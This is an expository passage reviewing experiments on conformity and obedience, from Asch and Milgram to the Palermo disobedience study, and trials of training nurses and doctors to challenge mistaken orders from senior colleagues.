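Bond and Smith collected 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where people put more weight on group goals. Across 44 close replications, the average error rate was 25%, lower than Asch's figure. A few researchers failed to find the effect, including Perrin and Spencer, who worked with British students around 1980 and called the original experiment a "child of its time". But several later studies in Britain and elsewhere in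 Europe found conformity close to Asch's level.

In 2021 Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment with students in Bern and analysed the answers of 202. Each participant sat with five people working for the researchers, who gave wrong answers on six trials. Participants gave the same wrong answer 33% of the time. The researchers paid a randomly chosen half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and this group's error rate was 25%. The reward was small, and a larger one might have reduced errors further. Some of the comparisons were difficult and nobody judged the lines alone, so a few of the errors may have been honest mistakes.

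Earlier experiments on payment gave conflicting results. In 1996 Robert Baron and colleagues tested 90 people on eyewitness tasks and offered some of them a chance to win $20 for accuracy. The prize halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense because a prize gives people more reason to report the right answer if they can see it, and more reason to copy others if they are unsure. If orders work the same way, high stakes would help people resist a plainly unlawful order but make them more likely to follow the group on a doubtful one. This is a guess based on one small experiment about identifying suspects.

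Group pressure also affects judgements that have no correct answer, which are closer to deciding whether an order is wrong. Franzen and Mader's participants answered five political questions after hearing other people's answers. When the others said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the others said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, and people may conform less on matters they care about.

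Personality tests would be of little use for finding people who resist group pressure. In the Bern experiment, intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no reliable connection with conformity. People who scored higher on openness conformed less, but the researchers want to see that result replicated before they rely on it.

Teaching people to be independent may not help much either. Asch drew his participants from three colleges, and the students at one of them had been taught to form their own convictions and stand up for them. They gave wrong answers on 33.4% of the trials, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asch was puzzled, and pointed out that these students often sat among friends they would have to face again, so they may have had the hardest test.

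Other studies suggest that familiar groups exert more pressure, though the results are mixed. Bond and Smith cite a Japanese experiment in which people conformed much more with friends than with strangers, and another in which the relationship made no clear difference. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Soldiers may therefore find it harder to dissent among comrades than students do among strangers.

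### When fellow participants refuse

Milgram combined group pressure with orders in a version of his experiment that had three teachers, two of them actors. One actor read out the questions, the other said whether the answers were right, and the participant gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, when the learner protested, the first actor refused to continue and sat down elsewhere in the room. The second did the same after 210 volts. The experimenter told the participant to carry on alone. Only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, while 26 of 40 did in the comparable version without the two rebels.

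One man who stopped after the second actor refused told Milgram, "The thought of stopping didn't enter my mind until it was put there". Another said he hadn't wanted to look callous to the other two. Most of those who refused denied that the actors' example had been decisive, and Asch's participants denied that an ally had made them independent, but the results suggest otherwise. People seem to be poor judges of how much a group affects them, so asking trainees whether their colleagues would influence them is unlikely to be informative.

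In one condition of Burger's 2009 experiment, participants saw a partner refuse. Of these 30 participants, 19 (63%) were still willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who had no such partner. The difference was not statistically significant. Miller points out that Burger changed several features of Milgram's version at once, which makes it hard to say why the results differed.

The number of refusers is a likely reason that Milgram's and Burger's results differed. In Milgram's experiment, both of the other teachers refused, so a participant who wanted to go along with his peers had to refuse too. Burger's participants saw only one person refuse, while the experimenter was telling them to continue. Similarly, Asch found that one person who contradicted a participant had almost no influence, while two had some. Burger thought that one refusal might not be enough to show participants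 what people normally do.

Burger's partner also refused earlier, before the participant had given any shocks. Burger wanted to make refusing early easier, but the timing may have made it harder. Milgram's first rebel stopped just after the learner demanded to be let out, so the participant saw someone refuse just when he had the best reason to refuse himself. Burger's participants had to remember their partner's example after pressing a series of switches themselves. Burger's partner also refused less dramatically than Milgram's rebels did.

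Burger's early stopping point, 150 volts, may have hidden an effect of dissent. At that voltage Milgram's first rebel was only beginning to object, and the second did not leave until 210 volts. Miller suggests that Burger's participants may not yet have felt enough conflict to look for a way out. They had heard the learner demand release only once, and Burger's screening may have removed the people most likely to feel that conflict.

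Chance could explain part of the result as well. With groups of 40 and 30, Burger's figures are compatible with anything from a drop in obedience of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 16. His experiment therefore can't rule out a useful effect from one refuser, but it suggests that an effect as large as the 55-point drop in Milgram's version is unlikely. However, Miller cites the Dutch experiments in which participants had to upset job applicants as further evidence that seeing someone defy authority has a powerful effect.

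### Training a first refuser

If refusals spread, training could have a larger effect on a group than on the average person tested alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people work in teams of four and each has a 10% chance of refusing a bad order unprompted. Once someone refuses, each of the others has a 60% chance of refusing too. About 25% of people would then refuse. If a course raised the chance of refusing unprompted to 20%, about 43% would refuse, a gain of 18 points. If nobody followed the first refuser, the gain would be 10 points.

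Asch's and Milgram's experiments support the assumption that people follow dissenters. They are not evidence that training can produce dissenters, because the dissenters in them were actors following instructions. To test whether training a few people would lead others to refuse, researchers would have to train one or two members of randomly chosen teams and observe their untrained colleagues. Testing trained people one at a time would miss any effect on those colleagues.

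A few refusals can also fail to spread. A psychology textbook published by Macmillan recounts the historian Christopher Browning's work on a German police battalion ordered to kill Jewish civilians in Poland in 1942. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men refused at once, and the rest went on to kill. In Milgram's laboratory, two people in a group of three refused, but in the battalion most men could still see nearly everyone around them complying.

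Mistaken refusals might also spread. Asch's dissenters helped participants resist the majority even when the dissenters' own answers were wrong, so a soldier who wrongly refuses a lawful order might encourage others to refuse it. The danger may be limited, because the dissenters mostly freed participants to say what they could already see, and someone who can see that an order is proper has no unspoken objection to voice. Neither Milgram nor Burger tested whether people would follow a peer who refused a proper order.

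The contrast between Milgram's two rebels and Burger's one suggests a less demanding kind of training. A course could teach people to support a colleague who has already objected for a good reason, instead of trying to make everyone brave enough to object first. Supporting someone probably takes less courage than going first, and the rest of the team would then see two people refuse instead of one.

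## Does learning about the obedience research make people less obedient?

The simplest way to train people to refuse would be to tell them what Milgram and Asch found. Someone who knows how often people give in, and why, might recognise the pressure and resist it. Gergen (1973), in *Social Psychology As History*, argued that publishing psychological findings changes the behaviour they describe, which psychologists call the *enlightenment effect*. He thought that knowledge liberates people, and that those who value their freedom resist doing what a theory predicts. Milgram expressed a similar hope when he wrote that people might be puppets of society, but that "perhaps our awareness is the first step to our liberation".

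If Gergen was right, people who have studied Milgram's experiments should obey harmful orders less often than people who haven't, and obedience should have fallen as the experiments became famous.

### People already expect to refuse

A lesson on obedience is less likely to change people who think they don't need it. Before publishing his results, Milgram asked several groups to forecast them. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, reports that Yale seniors expected 1.2% of participants to go to 450 volts, while 40 psychiatrists expected 0.125%, or one in 800. Milgram told a colleague that the psychiatrists had been very sure of themselves and "wrong by a factor of 500".

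Later forecasts were more accurate. In 1971 Don Mixon read people Milgram's own description of the procedure and asked how 100 American men would behave. Women expected about 34 of them to obey fully, and men expected about 44. The forecasts also changed when Mixon changed the description. Nobody predicted full obedience when the description made clear that the learner was in danger, but 90% did when it played down the signs of harm.

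Mixon concluded that forecasters and participants were responding to different situations. The experiment sounds more dangerous in a summary than it felt to participants, because a scientist beside them said the shocks would do no lasting damage. A lecture that makes Milgram's orders sound monstrous may therefore prepare people to refuse only orders that sound monstrous.

People may still underestimate obedience after seeing someone obey. In 1974 Günter Bierbrauer had people watch a re-enactment of a session that ended in full obedience, or play the teacher in it. Afterwards, they estimated on average that fewer than one person in eight would give the 450-volt shock. Bierbrauer had told them that the shocks were potentially dangerous, which may have lowered their estimates.

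People also misjudge themselves. In an experiment published in 2012 by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, a researcher asked Dutch students to help recruit other students for a risky study while hiding the risks from them, and 77% complied. In *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used nearly the same procedure with 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each of six conditions.

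The Palermo experimenter said he had kept six people in Rome from seeing or hearing anything for 24 hours. All had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored requests to stop. He now wanted students to undergo 72 hours of this, and said his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. He left each participant alone for two minutes to think. When he came back, he told the participant to write an enthusiastic message for the university newspaper, using at least one word such as "exciting" or "superb" and leaving out the dangers. The participants already had their €4 and knew they could keep it if they left. The experimenter did not use prods, and the session ended if anyone refused.

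One group only read about this situation and said what they would do. The others faced it.

| Condition | Refused |
|---|---|
| Students read a description and predict what they would do | 86% |
| Two other students object and refuse in the same room | 76% |
| The experimenter also asks for help at a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The student has just refused an unethical request from a professor | 42% |
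| The experimenter mentions that the previous student refused | 26% |
| The experimenter makes his request with no such addition | 21% |

Although 86% of students said they would refuse, only 21% of those who faced the basic situation did. Everyone who obeyed wrote the positive message, so none of them quietly sabotaged the task. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo caution that asking "What would you do?" may lead people to suspect that something is wrong, and that some participants may have thought they were doing the experimenter a favor. These explanations seem unlikely to account for a gap of 65 percentage points.

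The gap makes surveys a poor way to evaluate courses in moral courage, such as German civil-courage training or the lessons of the Heroic Imagination Project, a non-profit that Zimbardo founded. If 86% of untrained people already say they would refuse, a course can't raise that figure much. Even if it did, that would be no reason to think fewer people would comply with a real experimenter. The same caution applies to surveys that ask soldiers what they would do.

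In the Palermo experiment, students who heard that the previous participant had refused were hardly more likely to refuse themselves, and the difference could easily be chance. Two people refusing in the same room had a far larger effect. Hearing about a refusal is close to what a lecture offers, and these students heard about it only minutes before they had to decide.

Practice in refusing may help more than information. In one condition of the Palermo study, a professor first asked students to give false evidence against a colleague he saw as an obstacle to his career. All but five refused, and the researchers left those five out. Then 42% of the students who met the experimenter refused to obey him, twice the rate in the basic condition. Asch's participants, by contrast, did not stay independent after their partner joined the majority. The Palermo students may have kept resisting because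 they had first refused without an ally. But the two requests were only minutes apart, so the result doesn't show that the effect of practice lasts.

Some of the refusals had little to do with ethics. One student who heard about the extra meetings thought the sensory-deprivation research was valuable and refused only to avoid the meetings. Training might therefore increase refusals without changing how people judge orders.

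### A lecture that may have changed behaviour

Research on bystanders offers some evidence that teaching psychology can change what people do. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a summary for psychology students, describes an experiment with 80 introductory psychology students in four groups of 20. One group watched a 50-minute film about why bystanders often fail to help, and another heard a lecture on the same research. A third group heard a lecture on obesity, and the fourth heard no lecture.

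The film and lecture explained that people often assume someone else will help, take their cue from others who do nothing, and fear looking foolish if nobody needs help. Two weeks later, each student came to what seemed to be an unrelated study on communication. On the way, the student and a woman working for the researchers came across a man lying on the floor. The woman ignored him. Of the students who had learned about bystanders, 42.5% helped or tried to get help, compared with 25% of the others.

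The design is strong because the test came after a delay, in a different setting and without warning. The numbers are less convincing because each group had only 40 people. The percentages amount to 17 people compared with 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The lecture may have had no effect, or it may have raised helping by more than 30 percentage points.

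Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to obedience. Nobody had ordered the students to walk past the man. They mainly had to recognise that he might need help and that the woman's indifference was no reason to ignore him, as the lecture had explained. Milgram's participants mainly struggled to defy the experimenter, and learning why people obey gives no practice at doing that.

### Teaching people about Milgram

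Shelton's 1982 doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *The generalization of understanding to behaviour*, tested Gergen's idea more directly. She gave volunteers a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and used questions to check that they understood it. She then asked them to play the experimenter in a similar study, supervising a teacher who gave a learner increasing shocks.

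The volunteers knew that the learner was acting, but they didn't know that the teacher was acting too. According to Blass, the teacher grew anxious and angry as the shocks rose, came close to tears, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop. Although the volunteers had just read about an experimenter who pressed distressed people to go on, 22 of the 24 did the same at Shelton's request and kept ordering the teacher to continue until the shocks reached 450 volts.

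Shelton found that it hardly occurred to participants that what they had read might apply to their own situation. In a further study, she showed observers a video of the experiment, prompting some to look for several possible meanings in the events and telling others to watch small details of behaviour. The first group was better at working out what the experiment was testing. She concluded that knowledge influences behaviour only if it comes to mind at the time, and that many features of a situation can prevent this. A course might therefore do better to train people to stop and ask what is going on than to give them more facts about Milgram. However, Shelton's observers were under no pressure to obey, so her results don't show that people would still stop and ask when given an order.

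Blass mentions no comparison group that had not read the summary, so the reading could have reduced obedience a little. The closest comparison is probably Milgram's version in which another person pressed the switch, where obedience was almost the same as the 92% in Shelton's experiment. The roles differed because Shelton's volunteers gave the orders themselves, but there is no sign that the reading made them less obedient.

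The only other direct test that Blass describes is weaker. In a 1978 master's thesis, W. D. Brant ran a learning experiment with 44 undergraduates whose courses had included readings and lectures on obedience. Only four refused to take part after hearing the instructions. Brant thought this cast serious doubt on Gergen's claim, but he never checked whether the students had done the reading or attended the lectures. The students could also choose any shock level. When Milgram let people choose, they mostly gave mild shocks, so agreeing to take part is poor evidence of willingness to cause serious harm.

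Showing students Milgram's film may have the same limitation as a written summary. Blass showed students 12 minutes of it, ending just after Fred Prozi gave the 180-volt shock, and asked them to rank six explanations for why he kept going. They ranked the experimenter's scientific expertise and his right to give instructions highest, and Prozi's admiration for the experimenter lowest. The ranking was sensible, but Blass did not test what the students would do under orders. Shelton's volunteers could also explain Milgram's results, yet they behaved much as Milgram's experimenter had.

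Blass's review therefore contains no sound test of whether lessons on Milgram reduce obedience to harmful orders. To run one, researchers could randomly assign people to a lesson on obedience or on something else, then several weeks later put them in a situation that doesn't resemble Milgram's laboratory, so that they don't refuse only because they recognise the experiment. Researchers could use the Palermo task and add a legitimate request to see whether the lesson also makes people refuse that. They would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 21% to 31%.

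Some people say the research changed them. Milgram's 1974 book includes accounts from people who found the strength to resist authority after taking part in the experiments or learning about them. Blass quotes a letter from a man who took part in a similar experiment in Minnesota in 1967. The man wrote that he had learned to recognise and avoid situations where authority plays a large role, such as the military, and found this easier than defying authority once inside them.

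If that reaction is common, lessons on obedience could leave armies and other strict hierarchies with fewer members likely to object to a bad order, because people who take the lessons seriously may leave or never join.

### Obedience over the decades

Between 1983 and 1990, Blass asked students in 11 social psychology classes what Milgram would find if he repeated his experiment. About 40% expected less obedience, 39% expected the same amount and 11% expected more. Blass then compared the results of six of Milgram's own versions and 14 replications, published between 1963 and 1985. The rank correlation between a study's date and its obedience rate was 0.002, which means there was almost no relationship. Adding four studies in which the learner was close by made almost no difference.

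This is weak evidence against Gergen. The studies came from several countries and used different procedures, and their obedience rates ranged from 28% to 91%. With so few studies and such varied results, Blass could have missed a moderate rise or fall. Nobody knows how many participants had heard of Milgram, either. Publicity probably doesn't explain the low rates from 1972 to 1974, when four of the five studies found obedience of 40% or less. The next four studies found rates between 62.5% and 81%, even though more people had had time to hear about the research.

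More recent experiments, such as Burger's in 2009, show no clear fall in obedience either. But they are a poor test for an enlightenment effect, because researchers may exclude the people who know most about obedience research. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, for example, kept psychology students out of their Palermo sample because those students were more likely to know about it.

### Asking people to predict their own behaviour

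People's confidence that they would refuse may also be useful. In 1980 Steven Sherman found that people who predict their own behaviour too favourably tend to live up to the prediction. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the results of his three experiments. In each, some people predicted whether they would agree to a request before they received it, and others received it without predicting.

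| Request | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own views | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for a cancer charity for three hours | 4% | 48% | 31% |

The essay experiment is the most relevant to obedience, because people were asked to do something that conflicted with their opinions. Predicting their own response halved the share who agreed. However, the experiment had only 36 participants, and the essay harmed nobody.

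Later experiments applied the method to ordinary behaviour, with mixed results. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned students at Ohio State University the evening before the 1984 presidential election (*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, 1987). All 32 students asked to predict whether they would vote said they would. Excluding a few whose claims the researchers could not check, 87% of this group voted, compared with 62% of students who made no prediction. A similar experiment with 1,139 people before a 1986 Senate election found no effect, probably because almost all of them were going to vote anyway.

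In another experiment, in 1996, Spangenberg and Carl Obermiller gave 81 students a take-home quiz on which they could cheat. Among those who had predicted whether they would cheat, 51% were honest, compared with 29% of the others.

Asking people to predict their own behavior can also fail if they distrust the person asking. When a university asked its alumni whether they would donate, the question did not increase donations. The researchers suspected that alumni saw it as an attempt to manipulate them. Soldiers might be just as suspicious of a commander who asks whether they would refuse an unlawful order, or they might just give the approved answer.

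Asking people whether they intend or expect to do something has a small average effect on whether they do it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise refusals in the Palermo experiment from 21% to about 29%. But the effect was larger for behaviour that was easy and less risky, and refusing a superior is often difficult and risky. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on that analysis, note that another review from the same period reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using such questions in public health limited.

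Bocchiaro and Zimbardo did not then test the students who predicted their own behaviour, so their experiment can't show whether saying "I would refuse" makes people more likely to refuse. A new experiment could easily test this by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants for a prediction some days beforehand, then having all of them face the experimenter. The question takes less than a minute, so it would be worth adding to a course even if the effect were small.

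## Hospital staff trained to challenge senior doctors

Nurses can be as overconfident about refusing as the students in Palermo were. In the mid-1960s, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues asked 33 nurses and student nurses what they would do if an unknown doctor telephoned the ward and ordered an overdose, and 31 said they would refuse. When the researchers had a man make that call to 22 other nurses, 21 began to carry out the order, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. Hospitals now train staff to challenge mistaken orders, and researchers have tested some of that training in randomised trials.

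### An overdose ordered by telephone

The caller said he was Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse on night duty to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug, and the pills were harmless. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but Dr Smith ordered 20 mg for a patient. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The hospital did not allow telephone orders for medication, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of the nurses had ever met Dr Smith. An observer hidden on the ward stopped each nurse before a patient received anything.

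About half of the 21 nurses who complied told interviewers afterwards that they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Unlike many of Milgram's participants, these nurses either missed the problem or misjudged it, and more courage would not have helped those who missed it. The nurses also explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused, so a telephone order no longer seemed like a warning sign.

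In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, and only two prepared to give it. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was also familiar to them, and they could consult colleagues. The drop from 21 of 22 in the earlier study to 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. But three conditions had changed and 11 years had passed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

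Knowledge of the drug and the company of colleagues are more likely explanations than the doctor's name, because people usually find it easier to trust a doctor they know than a stranger. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order independently. A colleague can give a second opinion on the dose and, like Asch's ally, show the nurse that someone else also thinks it is wrong.

Having other people present doesn't always help someone refuse a harmful order. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues had 48 hospital teams resuscitate a simulated child while an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug for the heart rhythm. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when members were poor at challenging one another. Colleagues therefore help most when someone is willing to say what several of them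 may be thinking, which hospital courses try to teach.

### What the courses teach

Hospital courses, modeled on airline training, concentrate on what to say. The *two-challenge rule* requires someone who sees a danger to say so, and to repeat the warning if it has no effect. If the second warning also fails, the person should do something stronger, such as calling a more senior colleague. Trainers often teach people to combine an observation with a question about the other person's reasoning in each challenge. One of Hofling's nurses could have said, "The label gives a daily maximum of 10 mg, and you've asked for 20. Why does he need more?"

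*CUS* gives staff three phrases of increasing force: "I'm *concerned*", "I'm *uncomfortable*" and "this is a *safety issue*". A junior who can't think of a tactful sentence while a patient's oxygen is falling can use one of these.

Both tools help with the last of the four steps to a refusal, acting effectively. They may also make it easier to decide to object, but they don't help anyone notice a problem. The question in the two-challenge rule also helps when the junior is mistaken, because a doctor with a good reason for an unusual dose can explain the reason and the work continues. The trials below don't show whether training makes people challenge correct decisions more often, because they measured how people responded to a colleague's mistakes.

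### Short courses and what they changed

Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to anaesthesia residents, who are doctors in specialist training, and reported in 2009 that the residents became better at speaking up in simulated operations. O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, add that Pian-Smith's team had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up, and were surprised that the scores were not much higher. That warning also makes the result less relevant to real work, where staff are not told when to expect a mistake.

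The next trial tested experienced doctors. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes an experiment on 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston, all attending a compulsory course in managing crises. One group of 35 took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then faced a simulated operation. The other 36, the control group, did the simulation before the workshop. During the operation, one problem arose with a surgeon, one with a nurse and one with a fellow anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how participants responded to any of these problems.

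Rank alone does not explain why participants stayed silent. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25% of these anaesthesiologists spoke up to the colleague from their own specialty, and participants in both Boston's trial and Pian-Smith's were less likely to speak up to the nurse. If they had feared only their superiors, they would have found the nurse easiest to correct.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* reports that the obstacles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and fear of repercussions. Participants described knowing the other person well as both an obstacle and a help. They also said that having a set form of words helped, although the group that had just learned one did no better.

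Repeated practice looks more promising than a single workshop. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) reports on 22 beginners at a week-long simulation camp. All of them practised in four simulated cases, and a randomly chosen half also attended a teaching session on speaking up. Observers scored the trainees without knowing which group each was in. Scores rose over time in both groups, but the extra session did not make them rise faster. At follow-up, however, trainees who had attended the session rated themselves as more assertive, while the others' self-ratings had fallen back almost to their starting level.

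The researchers randomised only the teaching session, so every group did the simulations. The trainees may have improved because they practised, because they became more comfortable as anaesthetists during the week, or because they worked out what the observers were looking for. With 11 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a useful benefit from the teaching session.

*Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* (Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that found a large effect. Nursing students received one of two kinds of preparation three weeks before a simulation. One group read a case study on paper, with slides about the two-challenge rule. The other worked through an interactive video that made them choose what to say at several points and that they could repeat as often as they liked. In the simulation, each student had to give an injection while an actor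 playing a senior nurse pointed out the wrong place for it. Of the 44 students who used the video, 36 (82%) applied the two-challenge rule correctly, compared with 15 of the 39 (38%) in the paper group.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that people learn a form of words better by using it than by reading about it. But the assessors counted only challenges that paired an observation with a question. A student who said firmly "No, that's the wrong place" might have protected the patient just as well without getting credit. Another limitation is that the students challenged a nurse, not a doctor, and she gave way after the second attempt.

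### A failing intubation

An experiment with a doctor who would not listen is harder to dismiss. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tested 40 respiratory therapy students and 19 trainee paramedics at a college in Edmonton, Canada. In class about two weeks earlier, all of them had practised speaking up for a patient's safety. The researchers told them the experiment was about personality and learning.

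Each student walked into a room where a senior doctor, played by an actor, was repeatedly failing to put a breathing tube into a mannequin as the patient's oxygen level fell. The actor ignored or dismissed questions, suggestions and offers of help. To count as having challenged him, a student had to be direct, for example by telling him to stop or announcing that they were going to give the patient oxygen. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) did this. The two people who scored the recordings at first disagreed about eight students, because it is sometimes hard to tell a firm suggestion from a challenge.

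On average, the 21 who did not challenge the doctor made four suggestions or asked four questions, and read the oxygen level aloud five times. Those who challenged him averaged three of each. In some early sessions, the actor playing the doctor was so unsure of the procedure that he visibly did it wrong. One student asked, "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?" but never told him to stop. Hollander found the same pattern in Milgram's recordings.

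A week before the simulation, the researchers had randomly assigned half of the students to write about how obedience could lead to a medical error and what they would do to prevent it. The others wrote about something neutral, such as a holiday. The theory was that people want to act consistently with a position they have put in writing, much as they sometimes live up to predictions about their own behaviour. The exercise had no detectable effect. It may have been too brief, and the students did not know what it was for. With about 30 people in each group, the trial was also more likely than not to miss a real gain of 20 percentage points.

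Another change to the situation did much more than the writing exercise to get students to speak up. For half of the students, an actress played the patient's distressed sister, who questioned both the student and the doctor. Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of the 20 who met her challenged the doctor, compared with 6 of the 20 who did not meet her. Among the paramedics, the figures were 8 of 9 and 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Violato and colleagues think the sister drew attention to the falling oxygen and made the danger feel urgent. They had expected her to overload the students and make them more obedient, so the result needs repeating.

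Students who rated themselves more confident at managing a patient's airway were, if anything, less likely to challenge the doctor. This finding is tentative, because the statistical model behind it classified 74% of students correctly, compared with 64% for guessing that everyone would challenge him. It is still a reason to be wary of judging courses by how confident people feel afterwards.

Every student had taken the class on speaking up, so the 64% can't show whether the class helped. It does show how much room for improvement remained two weeks after the class. "They should have all spoken up," one of the instructors said.

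### When the doctor takes responsibility

During the simulation, the doctor could answer a student with, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." This encouraged students to displace responsibility onto the doctor, and some did. One had begun to ask for a change of plan, but on hearing the phrase said "yah ok" very softly and backed away from the bed.

All 21 students who failed to challenge the doctor heard the phrase, but so did 28 of the 38 who went on to challenge him, so most students who heard it still objected. The other ten challenged him before hearing it. These figures don't show how much the phrase reduced challenges, because slower and more hesitant students were the most likely to hear it. The actors also used it inconsistently, sometimes in reply to a simple question. To measure the effect, researchers would have to choose at random which students heard the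 phrase and have the actors say it at the same moment each time.

Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses, asking them to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a doctor. The nurses who had obeyed did not differ significantly from those who had refused in their backgrounds or in the circumstances of the order, but they did differ in whom they held responsible for the possible harm, as Milgram's theory would predict. These recollections are weak evidence that beliefs about responsibility led nurses to obey or refuse, since a nurse who obeyed has a reason to decide later that the doctor was responsible.

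Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, asked eight obstetrics residents about their reasoning soon after a simulation in which a supervisor decided to wait although the baby's heart trace called for an urgent caesarean. Some residents only reported the facts to the supervisor. One explained that a supervisor who decides to wait is "taking that responsibility on", and that a resident's job is to keep the supervisor informed. Others tried to steer the supervisor towards the right decision without openly disagreeing. Those who were ready to confront the supervisor described the responsibility as their own. "I just feel so responsible for their wellbeing," said one, who had been with the patient throughout.

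A few of the students in Edmonton answered the doctor similarly. "We're all responsible for the patient's condition," one told him. Fred Prozi had no such reply when Milgram's experimenter accepted responsibility. A course could have people rehearse one, such as "It's my responsibility too". Eight interviews and a handful of recorded remarks are not evidence that the reply would work, but it would be easy to test.

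### Two schools and a virtual patient

In 2022 some of the same researchers ran a randomised trial of a more active kind of training. They recruited respiratory therapy students from the Edmonton college and a similar one in Calgary. All the students had classroom teaching on speaking up, including the CUS phrases. A randomly chosen half also played a screen-based simulation in which they treated a patient with a severe asthma attack. To finish it, they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to change the treatment. They could play as many times as they liked.

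About two weeks later, each student faced an actor in a version of the failing intubation. This time the researchers told students the study's real purpose, which was to improve speaking up. They also raised the standard to three direct challenges. The anaesthetist ignored the first and met the second with the line about his responsibility. The session ended if the student challenged him a third time.

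The second test came months later, after the students had worked in hospitals. A doctor was inserting a thin tube into a patient's artery while the student checked the ventilator. The doctor broke the rules on sterility three times, each time more obviously. He wore unsterile gloves, then laid the tube on an unsterile pad and used it again, and finally threw it into a bin and took it back out. If a student objected, the doctor politely carried on, giving way only at the third challenge.

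| Students | Challenged the anaesthetist | Challenged the doctor months later |
|---|---|---|
| Played the virtual simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Did not play it | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Calgary | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Edmonton | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

The virtual simulation made no significant difference in either test. The trial was small, and the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 32, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In Calgary, all 9 students who had played the simulation used at least one CUS phrase with the anaesthetist, compared with 6 of the 11 who had not. This was the clearest sign that the simulation had taught anything. Yet across the two schools, 8 of the 13 students who failed to challenge the anaesthetist properly had also used at least one of the phrases.

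Months later, only 3 of the 34 students who came back used any of the CUS wording. Fewer students challenged the doctor as well. Of the 25 returning students who had successfully challenged the anaesthetist, 16 challenged the second doctor. The students may have forgotten the training, or they may not have connected it with a calm, routine procedure unlike the emergency they had practised. The trial can't separate these explanations because the second test was both later and in a different scenario. About a third of the students had also dropped out by then, mostly because of scheduling.

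### One instructor in Calgary

The gap between the schools was much larger than the gap between the groups that the trial was designed to compare. Calgary's students also reached their third challenge sooner, after 70 seconds on average compared with 89 in Edmonton, and asked fewer questions along the way. Calgary's 95% was the unexpected result, since Edmonton's 60% was close to the 58% recorded in the 2019 session of the earlier experiment, when 23 of 40 respiratory therapy students at the same Edmonton college challenged the doctor.

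When the researchers asked staff in Calgary what might explain the result, they described an instructor who often ran simulations, encouraged students to challenge authority, and practised it with them from the start of the programme. Staff in Edmonton could not name anyone with a similar role. The researchers therefore suggest that steady mentoring achieves what short courses do not. They compare this to a finding by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that students with a personal tutor did about two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class. On this view, speaking up is an advanced skill, like inserting a breathing tube, and an hour is too little time to teach it.

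The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers randomly assigned students to the virtual simulation, not to the schools, and the two schools may differ in whom they admit, how much simulation they offer, or how staff treat students in general. Different actors also played the anaesthetist, although ratings of their manner were similar. The study compared 20 students with 30, but as a test of mentoring it compared only two schools, one with a champion and one without. The researchers also looked for an explanation only after they had seen the result, and staff at almost any school could point to some feature that might explain it. The researchers describe the finding as anecdotal.

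The later test weakly supports the mentoring explanation, since Calgary's students were still well ahead after months of hospital work. But some of them did the second simulation in pairs, and a partner may have made it easier to speak up. A proper test would recruit at least a dozen training programmes, appoint a mentor in a random half, and compare the students a year or two later.

### Looking straight at the mistake

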